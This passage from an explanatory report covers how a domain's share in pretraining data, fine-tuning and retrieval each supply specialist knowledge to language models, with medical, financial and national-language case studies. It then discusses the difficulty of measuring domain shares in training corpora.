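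The models that had seen the domain from the start ended with a lower domain loss, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. They also forgot less, because they had less left to learn in the last stage. These differences sound tiny, but on proofs the early start was worth more than tripling the size of the model, and it raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by up to six points. When the researchers added 10% replay to the last stage of the ordinary music model, it still did worse than the early-start model without any replay. (The team works at DatologyAI, which sells data curation, so it has an interest in the conclusion that training data deserves early attention.)

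As with other repeated text, the best share fell as runs got longer, from 10% in runs of less than 30 billion tokens to 2% in runs of more than about 240 billion. With only 3 million or 30 million tokens of music, early mixing stopped helping in long runs and could do harm. For the 30-million-token set, adding the music in the last 20 billion tokens worked better than mixing it in early.

Baek and colleagues also tested how much the distance between the domain and the general text matters. They trained small models to translate from English to Japanese and varied the share of ordinary Japanese text in pretraining. Including translations from the start lowered the final loss by about 2% when Japanese made up 10% of the pretraining text, and by about 5% when it made up 0.1%. This fits the finding by Gu and colleagues that unfamiliar text is harder to add later. Nobody has a dependable way to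 measure the distance beforehand. Baek and colleagues tried five standard measures of similarity on their three domains, and the measures gave different answers about which was closest to web text. They could put the three in the right order only by training a model and looking at its final domain loss.

### BloombergGPT

Released models are a second source of evidence, because some developers publish the share of training data they gave to a field or language, and anyone can test their models against others.

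The best-known case is BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial data company Bloomberg described in 2023. Its corpus was 51% financial text, with 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. On five financial tasks it averaged 62.5, compared with 54.4 for BLOOM, an open general model with more than three times as many parameters. At the time this looked like strong support for training a specialist model on a large share of text from its own field.

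Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues tested OpenAI's general model GPT-4 on several of the same tasks. In a test of calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT had answered 43% of the questions correctly. GPT-4 answered more than 70% correctly, with no publicly known special training in finance. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out names of people and organisations, but GPT-4 did better on most of the tasks.

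Neither comparison isolates the effect of the 51% share. BLOOM was trained on text in 46 languages and with older methods. GPT-4 was trained with far more computation and then taught to follow instructions, and OpenAI has not published its size or its mixture. BloombergGPT's lead over BLOOM could come from better general training as well as from the financial text. Its deficit against GPT-4 shows that a large share of financial text does not make up for a large difference in everything else, but it does not show whether BloombergGPT would have been worse at finance with a share of 10%. To find out, Bloomberg would have had to train a second model of the same size on a different mixture, at the same expense.

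### Medical models against their own base models

Continued pretraining offers a fairer comparison, because the specialist and its base model have the same size, design and original training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) compared ten medical language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their base models, using 22 sets of questions, eight of them based on doctors' notes. Earlier evaluations had often used one prompt for every model, or compared a medical model with a general model other than its base. Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model separately and counted a win only when the difference was statistically significant.

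On the questions about doctors' notes, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their base models in 26.7% of cases, tied in 16.7% and did worse in 56.7%. When the researchers fine-tuned both models of each pair on the test's training questions, the medical models did better on questions of medical knowledge, with an average gain in accuracy of 1.6%, but showed no such advantage on the notes.

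Individual models differed widely from the average. In an earlier paper by the same team, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), the 70-billion-parameter OpenBioLLM won 30.8% of its comparisons and tied the rest, while Meditron-7B lost 76.9% and BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost 92.3%. Meditron is the most useful case here because its developers published the mixture, which was about 99% medical text and 1% general text. Training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on that mixture made it worse at answering medical questions.

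There are several possible reasons. The base models may already have been trained on much of the same material, since most developers of the medical models used PubMed articles, which are easy to collect. Research articles are also quite unlike doctors' notes, which contain abbreviations and half-sentences. And the medical models may have lost the ability to handle questions and prompts, which they need to show any medical knowledge. The study can't show which reason matters most. It also doesn't contradict the D-CPT law, which predicts the loss on medical text, because a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

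The ten models were also adapted to medicine in very different ways. Some were trained on additional articles, others on exam questions and conversations, and the makers of OpenBioLLM did not disclose their data. The results are therefore good evidence that adding public medical text often fails to improve a model, but they don't show what share of medical text would have worked best. The base models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer general models have more medical knowledge, so training on public articles would probably help them even less, though a hospital training on its private records might see a different result.

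### National-language models with published shares

Apertus, the Swiss model, and Meta's Llama 3 models offer something closer to a fair comparison of language proportions than most pairs do, because they were trained on similar numbers of tokens, about 15 trillion. About 40% of Apertus's text was in languages other than English, while Meta reports that about 8% of Llama 3's tokens were multilingual. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect in 11 languages, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus scored 66.5% and the Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 61.8%. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another in 15 languages, both scored about 45%.

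A share five times as large was associated with a gain of about five points on one test and no gain on the other. The Swiss team also filtered its data differently and used a different model design and training method, so the five points may not all come from the share. The 40% is a total across about 1,800 languages. An even split would give each language about 0.02% of the data, or 3.3 billion tokens, but a few large languages make up most of the 40%, so the total doesn't show how much of the data is in a small language such as Romansh.

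A language's share of the training data is hard to interpret without the total number of training tokens. CroissantLLM was trained on 3 trillion tokens, with roughly equal amounts of English and French, and it answered almost four times as many French factual questions as Qwen3-1.7B in the comparison described earlier. Qwen's developers report 36 trillion tokens for the Qwen3 family. If only about 4% of those were French, Qwen3-1.7B would have been trained on as many French tokens as CroissantLLM. Qwen3's French share is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Qwen model did worse because it had less French, because the French was mixed with so much other data, or because its French text contained fewer facts about France.

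The German runs by Thede and colleagues avoid these problems because only the mixture changed. Training on German alone lowered Qwen3.5's loss on German text from 2.164 to 1.793. Yet some of the largest drops in general test scores were in the multilingual group, which includes German versions of two of the tests. The published figure is an average over several languages, so German scores may have fallen less than those in other languages. Still, a ministry that looked only at the German loss would have concluded that the training had clearly succeeded.

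## Fine-tuning and retrieval as other ways to supply domain knowledge

A hospital can make a finished model more useful in medicine by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples or giving it a store of documents to search, without changing its pretraining mixture or continuing its pretraining on billions of tokens. Fine-tuning is mainly good for changing how a model answers, and retrieval for giving it particular facts. Which one produces more correct answers depends on the questions, the documents and the model.

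### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters much as pretraining does, to make the answers in its training examples more likely. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Many developers therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of new ones.

Most of a model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. As *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains, LoRA represents the change to a matrix *W* as the product of two much thinner matrices:

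$$W_{\text{new}} = W + AB$$

If *W* has *m* rows and *n* columns, then *A* has *m* rows and *r* columns, and *B* has *r* rows and *n* columns, where the rank *r* is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 16 trains 131,072, less than 1% as many. The developer can also store the two thin matrices separately and remove or replace them later. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) examines whether such modules could store facts and be swapped as needed.

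Evidence is mixed on whether a smaller change to the model causes less forgetting. The survey of LoRA variants cites experiments in which LoRA kept a model closer to its pretrained knowledge than full fine-tuning did. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the two methods when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had learned about the same amount with each. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the fully fine-tuned model learned to answer 191 questions and forgot 264 that it had answered correctly before. With LoRA, it learned 193 and forgot 286. In other experiments, LoRA may have seemed to reduce forgetting partly because the model learned less.

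### Why habits change more easily than facts

*Gradual Learning* (2024) describes a widely held view that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them style and how to use that knowledge. One likely reason is that fine-tuning data repeats a style far more often than it repeats a fact. In a set of 16,000 short questions and answers, every example teaches the model to answer briefly, but perhaps only one contains a given fact. Very few examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour, as in the experiment by Baines and colleagues, where 164 examples changed how a model assigned crews to ships.

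Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, separated the two kinds of learning. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, such as the capital of a district. They kept other known facts out of training to see what the model would forget. In some runs they updated only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, or only the feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to storing facts.

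| What the training updated | New facts learned | Known facts in the training set | Known facts kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All layers, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When fine-tuning updated only the attention layers, the model learned to answer in the required form and kept nearly all of its old knowledge, but it learned almost none of the new facts. This approach suits a developer who wants to change the model's tone or format, but not one who wants to add facts.

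### How new facts can lead to false answers

The table also shows that when facts were added in the ordinary way, accuracy fell to 78% on facts that the model had known before training and that weren't in the training set. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues had studied this effect two years earlier in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They first asked the model each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples. If it never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They sorted the other facts by how consistently the model got them right. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different kinds of facts and tested them on other questions.

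The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on separate validation questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through a mixed training set, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The unknown facts had done almost no harm by then, but they became harmful with longer training, as the following results for single types of fact show. The last column covers test questions that the original model had always answered correctly.

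| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on well-known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Rarely answered correctly | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect in mixed training sets with a simple formula:

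$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* is the fraction of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned everything. Stopping training early avoids this drop, but the model then hasn't learned most of the new facts, and teaching it those facts may have been the reason for fine-tuning.

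According to the summary in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), later experiments found the same problem in longer answers and in ordinary instruction data. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined which new facts do the most damage, using invented people with four kinds of facts, such as their university and the subject they studied. When all the training facts of one kind were new, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew of that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy also fell on other kinds of facts, including real ones from Wikidata. Even a small number of new facts did serious damage if the training set contained no known facts of the same kind. Adding a small amount of material the model already knew near the end of training undid much of the harm.

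The reason appears to be interference between similar facts. Dang and colleagues found that after learning new facts, the model paid less attention to the name of the person in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model facts about invented places, which were named with either realistic names or random codes. After learning that "Bergadena" was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Facts about random codes caused almost no forgetting, even when there were a million of them, so limited capacity alone does not explain the forgetting.

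If interference is the cause, a developer can reduce it. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model when its predictions move away from those of an earlier copy of itself. The copy had learned the question format but none of the new facts. With this penalty, accuracy on the other known facts fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA and other methods that restrict the parameters instead of the predictions gave much less protection. Self-distillation also reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7 when the model was trained on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples. False answers are therefore a common but avoidable side effect of teaching facts by fine-tuning, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

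### How retrieval finds and uses a document

Retrieval doesn't change the model, so it can't damage what the model has stored. It can still make answers worse, because indexing, search, selection and answering all have to work.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. The developer splits the documents into passages of perhaps 500 or 1,000 tokens. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The simplest failure is that the right document isn't in the store. Splitting can also separate a drug's dose from the description of the patients it applies to. In *Generation-Augmented Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) list this kind of fragmentation among the main weaknesses of retrieval in specialised fields.

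During search, the embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the system finds the passages with the most similar vectors. Some systems also match keywords. The retrieved passages are often about the right disease but don't contain the answer. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts checked a typical system on 100 questions from patients and 100 exam-style questions. On average, only 21.8% of the 16 top-ranked passages contained a fact needed for a good answer, and for 31% of the questions, none did.

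The system then selects a few passages for the prompt. A common method is reranking, in which another model processes the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the candidates by relevance. The answering model also selects among the passages it receives when it cites some and not others. In the medical test, 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited just under half of the relevant passages it received.

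In the last step, the model may fail to use a good passage or may rely on a bad one. Guruprakash and Krithika (2026), in *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, warn that a model given the wrong passage will quote it faithfully. Kim and colleagues found that when none of the passages contained a needed fact, models were less likely to mention that fact than when they had no passages at all. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate at which it mentioned the fact fell from 46.7% without passages to 39.4% with them. When the model received and cited a passage containing the fact, the rate rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. Overall, retrieval reduced the percentage of GPT-4o's responses that the experts judged factual from 68% to 62%.

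### Direct comparisons

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared fine-tuning with retrieval on all 1,273 questions in the MedQA test set. Buskila tested Gemma 3, a general model with 4 billion parameters, and MedGemma, a version of the same model that Google had adapted to medicine. Each model answered the questions with and without three passages retrieved from a store of explanations written for a different medical exam.

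| Model | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (general) | 46.4% | 47.3% |
| MedGemma (medical) | 53.3% | 51.4% |

Medical training raised accuracy by 6.8 points, while retrieval made no statistically significant difference to either model. Retrieval still changed many individual answers. The general model got 156 questions right only with retrieval and 145 right only without it. Google's medical training, which Buskila calls "fine-tuning", also included images and was much more extensive than a typical hospital could afford. The result is therefore better evidence about choosing a ready-made medical model than about fine-tuning one.

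Retrieval did much better in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026). A multi-hop question requires the model to combine two or more facts. Yang and colleagues compared retrieval with continued pretraining on the same text and with fine-tuning on questions and answers. They used an established set of science questions and a new set about events in 2024, after the models' training data ended. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, with science scores averaged over seven fields.

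| Method | Older science questions | Questions about 2024 events |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 25% |
| Original model | 35% | 28% |
| Continued pretraining | 36% | 32% |
| Retrieval | 61% | 65% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 81% |

On questions about the 2024 events, the original model did little better than guessing. Retrieval added 38 to 43 points across the three models tested, while continued pretraining added only 4 to 7, although the training text contained the answers. The continued pretraining used LoRA with a low learning rate, so these results may understate what the method can do.

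Fine-tuning did better on both sets, but the comparison favours it. One AI model wrote the training questions about 2024 and another wrote the test questions, both from the same short passages, so many test questions probably covered facts that had already come up in training. The fine-tuned models also had a special output for choosing between the options, while the others had to produce the right letter. A hospital can't write training questions about every fact its doctors will need, so it shouldn't expect the same advantage.

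In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed that a model can learn a collection of documents well enough to beat retrieval if it is trained on them in enough different forms. They used a large model to rewrite the documents and write questions with explained answers, then trained smaller models on a mixture of both. In their first main test, 265 fictional stories became 700 million tokens of training text, about 400 times the original amount. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then correctly answered 67.0% of questions about the stories without access to the text, compared with about 65.3% for retrieval. An improved version of the method beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and subject, including both tests on medical records.

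Questions with explained answers helped even when they came from an unrelated subject. Training on questions about medical records made it easier for the model to learn the stories, presumably because it taught the model to recall facts and reason from them. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have added facts here partly by changing how the model uses facts in general.

The two approaches also work well together. When the models that Han and colleagues had trained on a collection could also search it, they scored 9.1% higher on average, in relative terms, than the original models with retrieval. In *Knowledge Augmented Finetuning Matters in both RAG and Agent Based Dialog Systems* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a small model fine-tuned on customer-service conversations gave callers the information they had asked for only 1.1% of the time. This rose to 14.5% when both the training and the test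 included retrieved documents, and to 14.7% in a version that chose when and where to search. The model was based on GPT-2, from 2019, so the 0.2-point difference is weak evidence about modern agents, which can rephrase a failed search and try again.

### Why the results differ

The kind of question explains part of the disagreement. A question about an obscure date may need only the right passage, but an exam question that describes a patient and asks for the next step also needs reasoning, so another passage may not help. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correctly answered 1.5% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and 74.0% with retrieval and reranking. But retrieval also raised the same model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 48.7% to 56.8%, so it can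 help with reasoning too, perhaps by supplying similar worked examples.

The document store matters as much as the questions. Yang and colleagues wrote their questions about 2024 from the same articles they put in the store, so it always contained the answers. Buskila's store held explanations for a different exam, and nobody checked how many of the MedQA questions could be answered from it. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the top 16 passages contained only 40.7% of the facts experts considered essential.

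Better search can change the result even with the same documents. In *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the embedding model, the answering model or both. They tested them on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works of varying fame.

| What they fine-tuned | Relevant documents among the top five | Exactly correct answers |
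|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 17.4% | 12.6% |
| Embedding model | 30.8% | 18.2% |
| Answering model | 17.4% | 32.1% |
| Both | 30.8% | 40.6% |

Training the answering model helped more than improving the search. Part of this gain probably came from the form of the answers, because an answer counted as correct only if its wording exactly matched the reference answer, and training teaches a model to give short answers. The search still missed most of the relevant documents after the embedding model was fine-tuned.

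Kim and colleagues improved their medical system by having it write out its reasoning about a question before searching, and by adding a filter, trained on the experts' judgements, to remove irrelevant passages. The improved system did better than the ordinary one with all nine models tested, including GPT-5.4. But retrieval helped less when a model was already strong without it, and it did not help the two strongest models at all. On medical questions with well-established answers, the best models may already have learned most of what the passages contain.

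Very small models may also gain little from retrieval, for a different reason. They sometimes can't read several passages and solve a problem at the same time, which Buskila suggests as one explanation for the MedQA result. Retrieval may therefore help mid-sized models most, because they can use a passage but don't already know the answer. Results from the two studies in the next part fit this idea.

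Even a large model can't have learned about something that happened after its training. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. A good result on an old exam is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer questions about recent drug approvals.

### Dividing text between pretraining and a document store

A developer who is still planning a model can choose whether to put a given text in the pretraining corpus, the document store or both. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model a document store made from other parts of the same collection, and fitted a formula to estimate how much extra pretraining would have given the same improvement as retrieval.

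For models trained on fewer than about five tokens per parameter, additional text was more useful in pretraining than in the retrieval store. Above that ratio, a token in the store could replace several tokens of pretraining. A store of only one token per parameter, or 3 billion tokens for the largest model, typically gave 91% of the largest improvement that Singh and colleagues measured.

Developers now usually train models on far more than five tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus model was trained on nearly 1,900. This suggests that specialised text is often worth keeping in a retrieval store even if the developer also uses it for pretraining. But Singh and colleagues compared numbers of tokens, not total costs. A model trains on a text once or a few times, whereas retrieval adds a search and a longer prompt to every question. They used general web text and general tests,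 so their threshold may not apply to medicine or law.

Text that a model has already trained on is still useful in a retrieval store. For models with 728 million parameters or more, a store made from the model's own training data gave 72% to 92% of the benefit of one made from new text. Fang and colleagues found something similar at a larger scale when they pretrained models on a mixture that included Wikipedia and biomedical papers, then let the models search the same collection. Retrieval raised a 6.4-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores by 16.6 points in college medicine and 17.0 in international law. Including a text in the mixture evidently doesn't ensure that a model can use the information in it.

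Retrieval raised scores on MMLU as a whole by as much as training with about five times the computation. This multiple rose from 5.3 for the smallest training budget to 7.2 for the next, then fell to 2.9 for the largest. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, found that retrieval raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions more for larger models, but their largest model had only 3 billion parameters. Both results are consistent with retrieval helping more as models learn to use the passages well, then less as they need them less.

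### Corpus share, fine-tuning and retrieval compared

| | Share in the pretraining corpus | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | All the parameters, along with everything else the model learns | All the parameters, or a small added set | The text in the model's input |
| How precisely a developer can aim it | At a broad field or language | Well at a format or habit, less well at single facts | At a single document, if the search finds it |
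| Speed of updating | Requires a new pretraining run or continued pretraining | Requires a short training run and new tests | Takes effect once the new document is in the index |
| Main side effects | Less text from other fields, and more repetition if text is scarce | Forgetting, and errors about similar facts | Irrelevant passages can mislead the model, and every question costs more |
| Can an outsider check which source produced an answer? | Usually not, even if the developer publishes the corpus | Usually not, even if the developer publishes the examples | Partly, if the system shows the passages it used |

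The last row needs a caveat about retrieval, because a citation shows which source the model named, and this may not be the source of its answer. In the test by Kim and colleagues, 34.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's references were not among the passages it was given. The researchers checked a sample of these and could not confirm the existence of 77%. An outsider checking where an answer came from needs a record of the retrieved passages as well as the model's list of references.

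Fine-tuning can cost more than pretraining once the cost of running the model is included. According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, pretraining a one-billion-parameter model with some specialist text costs more than fine-tuning an existing three-billion-parameter one, but the smaller model is cheaper to run and becomes cheaper overall after about a trillion tokens of use. Few hospitals will process that many tokens, though a company with millions of users might.

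### A change in a national drug guideline

Suppose a national agency lowers the maximum daily dose of a painkiller from 4 grams to 3 grams for patients over 65. A hospital wants its model to give the new limit to older patients and keep the old one for everyone else. (The drug and the numbers are invented.)

Raising the share of medical text in the corpus would hardly help. If 2,000 documents give the old dose limit and 20 give the new one, doubling the medical share means that the old limit appears 4,000 times in training and the new one 40 times, so the old limit is still a hundred times as common. The developer could remove the old documents, but many of them would be right about everything else, and the old limit is still correct for younger adults. Cleaning the corpus would also have to wait for the next training run to have any effect.

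Fine-tuning can teach the new limit directly. The hospital could write questions about patients of different ages, with answers that explain the limit. The training set should also include doses the model already knows, because the results of Dang and colleagues suggest that training only on new doses would do the most damage. Self-distillation could reduce the damage further. Updating only the attention layers would not work, because the model would probably learn the style of the answers but not the new dose.

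The hospital would probably also need many versions of the guideline. In experiments by Han and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model needed about 100 times as much synthetic text as the original stories contained to match retrieval, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model needed about 800 times as much. For a guideline of 10,000 tokens, this would mean 1 million to 8 million tokens, which is affordable. Testing would take more work. The hospital would have to check the dose for younger patients, the doses of drugs with similar names and the model's general medical knowledge, and repeat these tests after the next change. If it used LoRA, it could at least remove this year's module before training the next one.

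With retrieval, the hospital could replace the old guideline in the document store with the new one. The model could use the new guideline immediately, even if its training had included nothing about the drug. O'Brien and colleagues found that models could answer questions on a subject missing from their training when given the right documents. A pharmacist could also open the retrieved passage and check its date.

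But each step could fail. When the system splits the guideline, "3 grams" could end up in a different passage from "over 65". A search for the drug's brand name could miss a document that uses only its chemical name. An old hospital protocol that repeats the 4-gram limit could rank above the new guideline. The model could also receive the right passage, cite it and still give the dose it learned in training.

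Retrieval is the best place to start for this change because the new rule is short, exact and likely to change again. Fine-tuning can help by teaching the model to search before it gives a dose and to quote the passage with its date. The hospital can then ask the model about patients aged 64 and 66, first with the new guideline in the retrieval store and then without it. If the answers are the same both times, the model is probably relying on what it learned in training, and the next change to the guideline may not change the doses patients get.

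## Measuring the share of a domain in a training corpus

The experiments so far treat a domain's share as a known number. A developer who controls the training run can know it almost exactly, but only after choosing a unit, a total to divide by and a definition of the domain. Outsiders usually can't measure it without the developer's help.

### One corpus, five percentages

Suppose a developer collects a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, of which 20 billion are medical. Medicine's stored share is 2%. The developer then trains a model on 1 trillion tokens and includes the medical text five times. That makes 100 billion medical tokens, a sampled share of 10%. If 30 billion of those medical tokens fall in a final stage of 100 billion tokens, that stage is 30% medical.

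| What the developer counts | Medical tokens | All tokens | Medical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collected corpus | 20 billion | 1,000 billion | 2% |
| Text the model saw, counted once | 20 billion | 920 billion | 2.2% |
| Training before the final stage | 70 billion | 900 billion | 7.8% |
| The whole training run | 100 billion | 1,000 billion | 10% |
| The final stage | 30 billion | 100 billion | 30% |

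All five figures are correct, though the second holds only if no other text repeats. A developer selling the model to hospitals could quote 30%, and a developer in a dispute with medical publishers could quote 2%.

In some runs the shares change during training in response to signals such as the loss. The survey by Chen and colleagues calls this dynamic mixing. The developer can report an average share afterwards but can't state it exactly in advance.

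A developer who fixes the data mixture in advance can match the target proportions closely. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish language model, describes a recipe file that sets the mixture before training instead of leaving it to random draws. The largest gap among the five groups of text was for high-quality Turkish text, which had a target of 20.7% and ended at 20.83%.

The share in a settings file can also differ a lot from the share in training. Models train on sequences of fixed length, and the software that packs documents into them may throw away whatever doesn't fit. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), the packing software discarded between 30% and 44% of the selected text, depending on the tokenizer, and it discarded more from some languages than from others. The Chinese share was 38% higher than in the selected text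 with one tokenizer, and the Tamil share was 41% lower with another that was built only on English. A drop of 41% would turn a planned 5% into about 3%.

### Tokens, words and bytes

A tokenizer poorly suited to a language splits that language's words into more pieces, which inflates its share of the tokens. If 10% of the words in a corpus were Hindi and the rest English, Hindi would make up 9.5% of the tokens with Pundalik and colleagues' tokenizer and 27.6% with Qwen's, based on the tokens-per-word figures they published. A developer could therefore raise the Hindi percentage by choosing a worse tokenizer, without giving the model any more Hindi text to learn from.

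Counting bytes removes the dependence on the tokenizer but inflates Hindi's share relative to English, because UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses three bytes for a Hindi letter and one for an English letter. Words are a fairer unit for Hindi and English, but they don't work for Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

### Translated, synthetic and mixed text

A Welsh translation of an English article about diabetes could count towards the Welsh share, the medical share or both. If it counts towards both, the shares no longer add up to 100%. A national-language project may also want to exclude machine translations, since they add no text written by Welsh speakers.

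Synthetic text can inflate a domain much further. Han and colleagues turned a set of stories into about 400 times as much training text. At that rate, 50 million tokens of clinical guidelines would become 20 billion tokens, as much as the whole medical collection in the example. The developer could truthfully report five passes through its medical text, although the model would train on some version of each guideline about 2,000 times.

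Many pages also cover several subjects. A news report on a hospital strike may contain two paragraphs about infections, but counting by document classifies the whole report as either medical or non-medical. Filtering experiments by Rathi and Radford suggested that these scattered passages matter.

### How developers assign text to domains

The simplest way to label a document's domain is by its source. Everything from PubMed is labelled biomedical, and checking a document's source takes no judgement. Web pages come from too many sources for this to be practical. Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 websites with more than 1,000 pages each in their web corpus, and 14.7 million smaller ones.

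They sorted the pages by subject instead. They drew up 24 topics using existing web directories, used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to label sample pages, and revised the topic definitions after reading the labels. Labelling the whole corpus with this model would have taken too much computation, so they trained a 140-million-parameter classifier to imitate it. They trained the classifier first on a million labels from a smaller Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one.

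Each page gets a single label, for its most prominent topic. "Health" includes veterinary science and wellness, but health insurance counts as finance and biology as science. "Crime & Law" excludes the legislative process, which counts as politics, and financial crime and litigation, which count as finance. A law ministry that read only the category name could badly misjudge what the percentage covers.

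Wettig and colleagues found that a page's format, such as tutorial or academic writing, was nearly independent of its topic. Health made up 6.5% of the corpus and academic writing 2.7%, so if topic and format were completely independent, academic writing about health would make up less than 0.2%. The real figure may be higher, but a developer who counts only papers as "medical text" will still report a far smaller share than one who counts any page about health.

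Clustering divides a corpus into groups without anyone having to define them first. An embedding model represents each page as a vector, and an algorithm groups pages with similar vectors. Wettig and colleagues made 24 clusters this way. The clusters followed topic much more closely than format, and they worked nearly as well as the predefined topics for tuning a mixture. However, they are a poor basis for reporting a domain's share, because they come without names and there may be no cluster that matches what a doctor would call medicine.

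Filtering also changes the shares, even if nobody intends it to. When Wettig and colleagues kept only the pages that one filter rated most educational, health rose from 6.5% to 14.3% of the text. With another quality filter, it rose only to 7.6%. A developer who publishes a share therefore has to say at what point in the pipeline they measured it.

### Labelling error and sampling error

Classifiers make mistakes, and these do the most damage when the domain is small. If *h* is the true share, *s* the fraction of medical text that the classifier detects, and *f* the fraction of other text that it wrongly labels as medical, then

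$$\text{measured share} = s\,h + f\,(1-h)$$

If 2% of a corpus is medical, a classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% will label 6.8% of the corpus medical (1.9% correctly and 4.9% wrongly). More than two thirds of the text it labels medical is about something else.

| True share | Measured share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 2% | 6.8% |
| 4% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 14.0% |
| 30% | 32.0% |

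A corpus with no medical text would appear to be 5% medical, and doubling the true share from 2% to 4% would raise the measured share by only about a quarter.

Sampling error is much smaller than the classifier's error. If doctors correctly label 4,000 randomly chosen items, they will find about 80 medical ones, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points. The classifier was off by 4.8 points, and running it on a billion more pages wouldn't reduce that error.

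In principle, the developer can correct the measured share by solving the formula for *h*, but the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the rate is really 6% and the developer believes it is 5%, the corrected share comes out at 3.1% instead of 2%. Even estimating the rate from 4,000 pages known to be non-medical would leave an uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points in the corrected share. Hand-labelling 4,000 random items takes about the same work and is more accurate, so it is a better way to measure a single share, though the developer still needs the classifier to sort the corpus.

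The random sample has to represent tokens, not documents. If medical documents average 5,000 tokens and all others average 1,000, medicine could be 2% of the tokens but only 0.4% of the documents. Picking random positions in the text and labelling the passage around each one avoids this mismatch.

Real classifiers are roughly as accurate as the invented one. The topic classifier agreed with the large Llama model on 93.5% of pages overall and 87.1% for the worst topic. But Wettig and colleagues counted only the 86% of pages on which the large model was at least 75% confident. The large model is also an imperfect standard, since it changed its label on about 2% of these pages when they reordered the categories and examples in its prompt.

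### Estimating shares from the tokenizer

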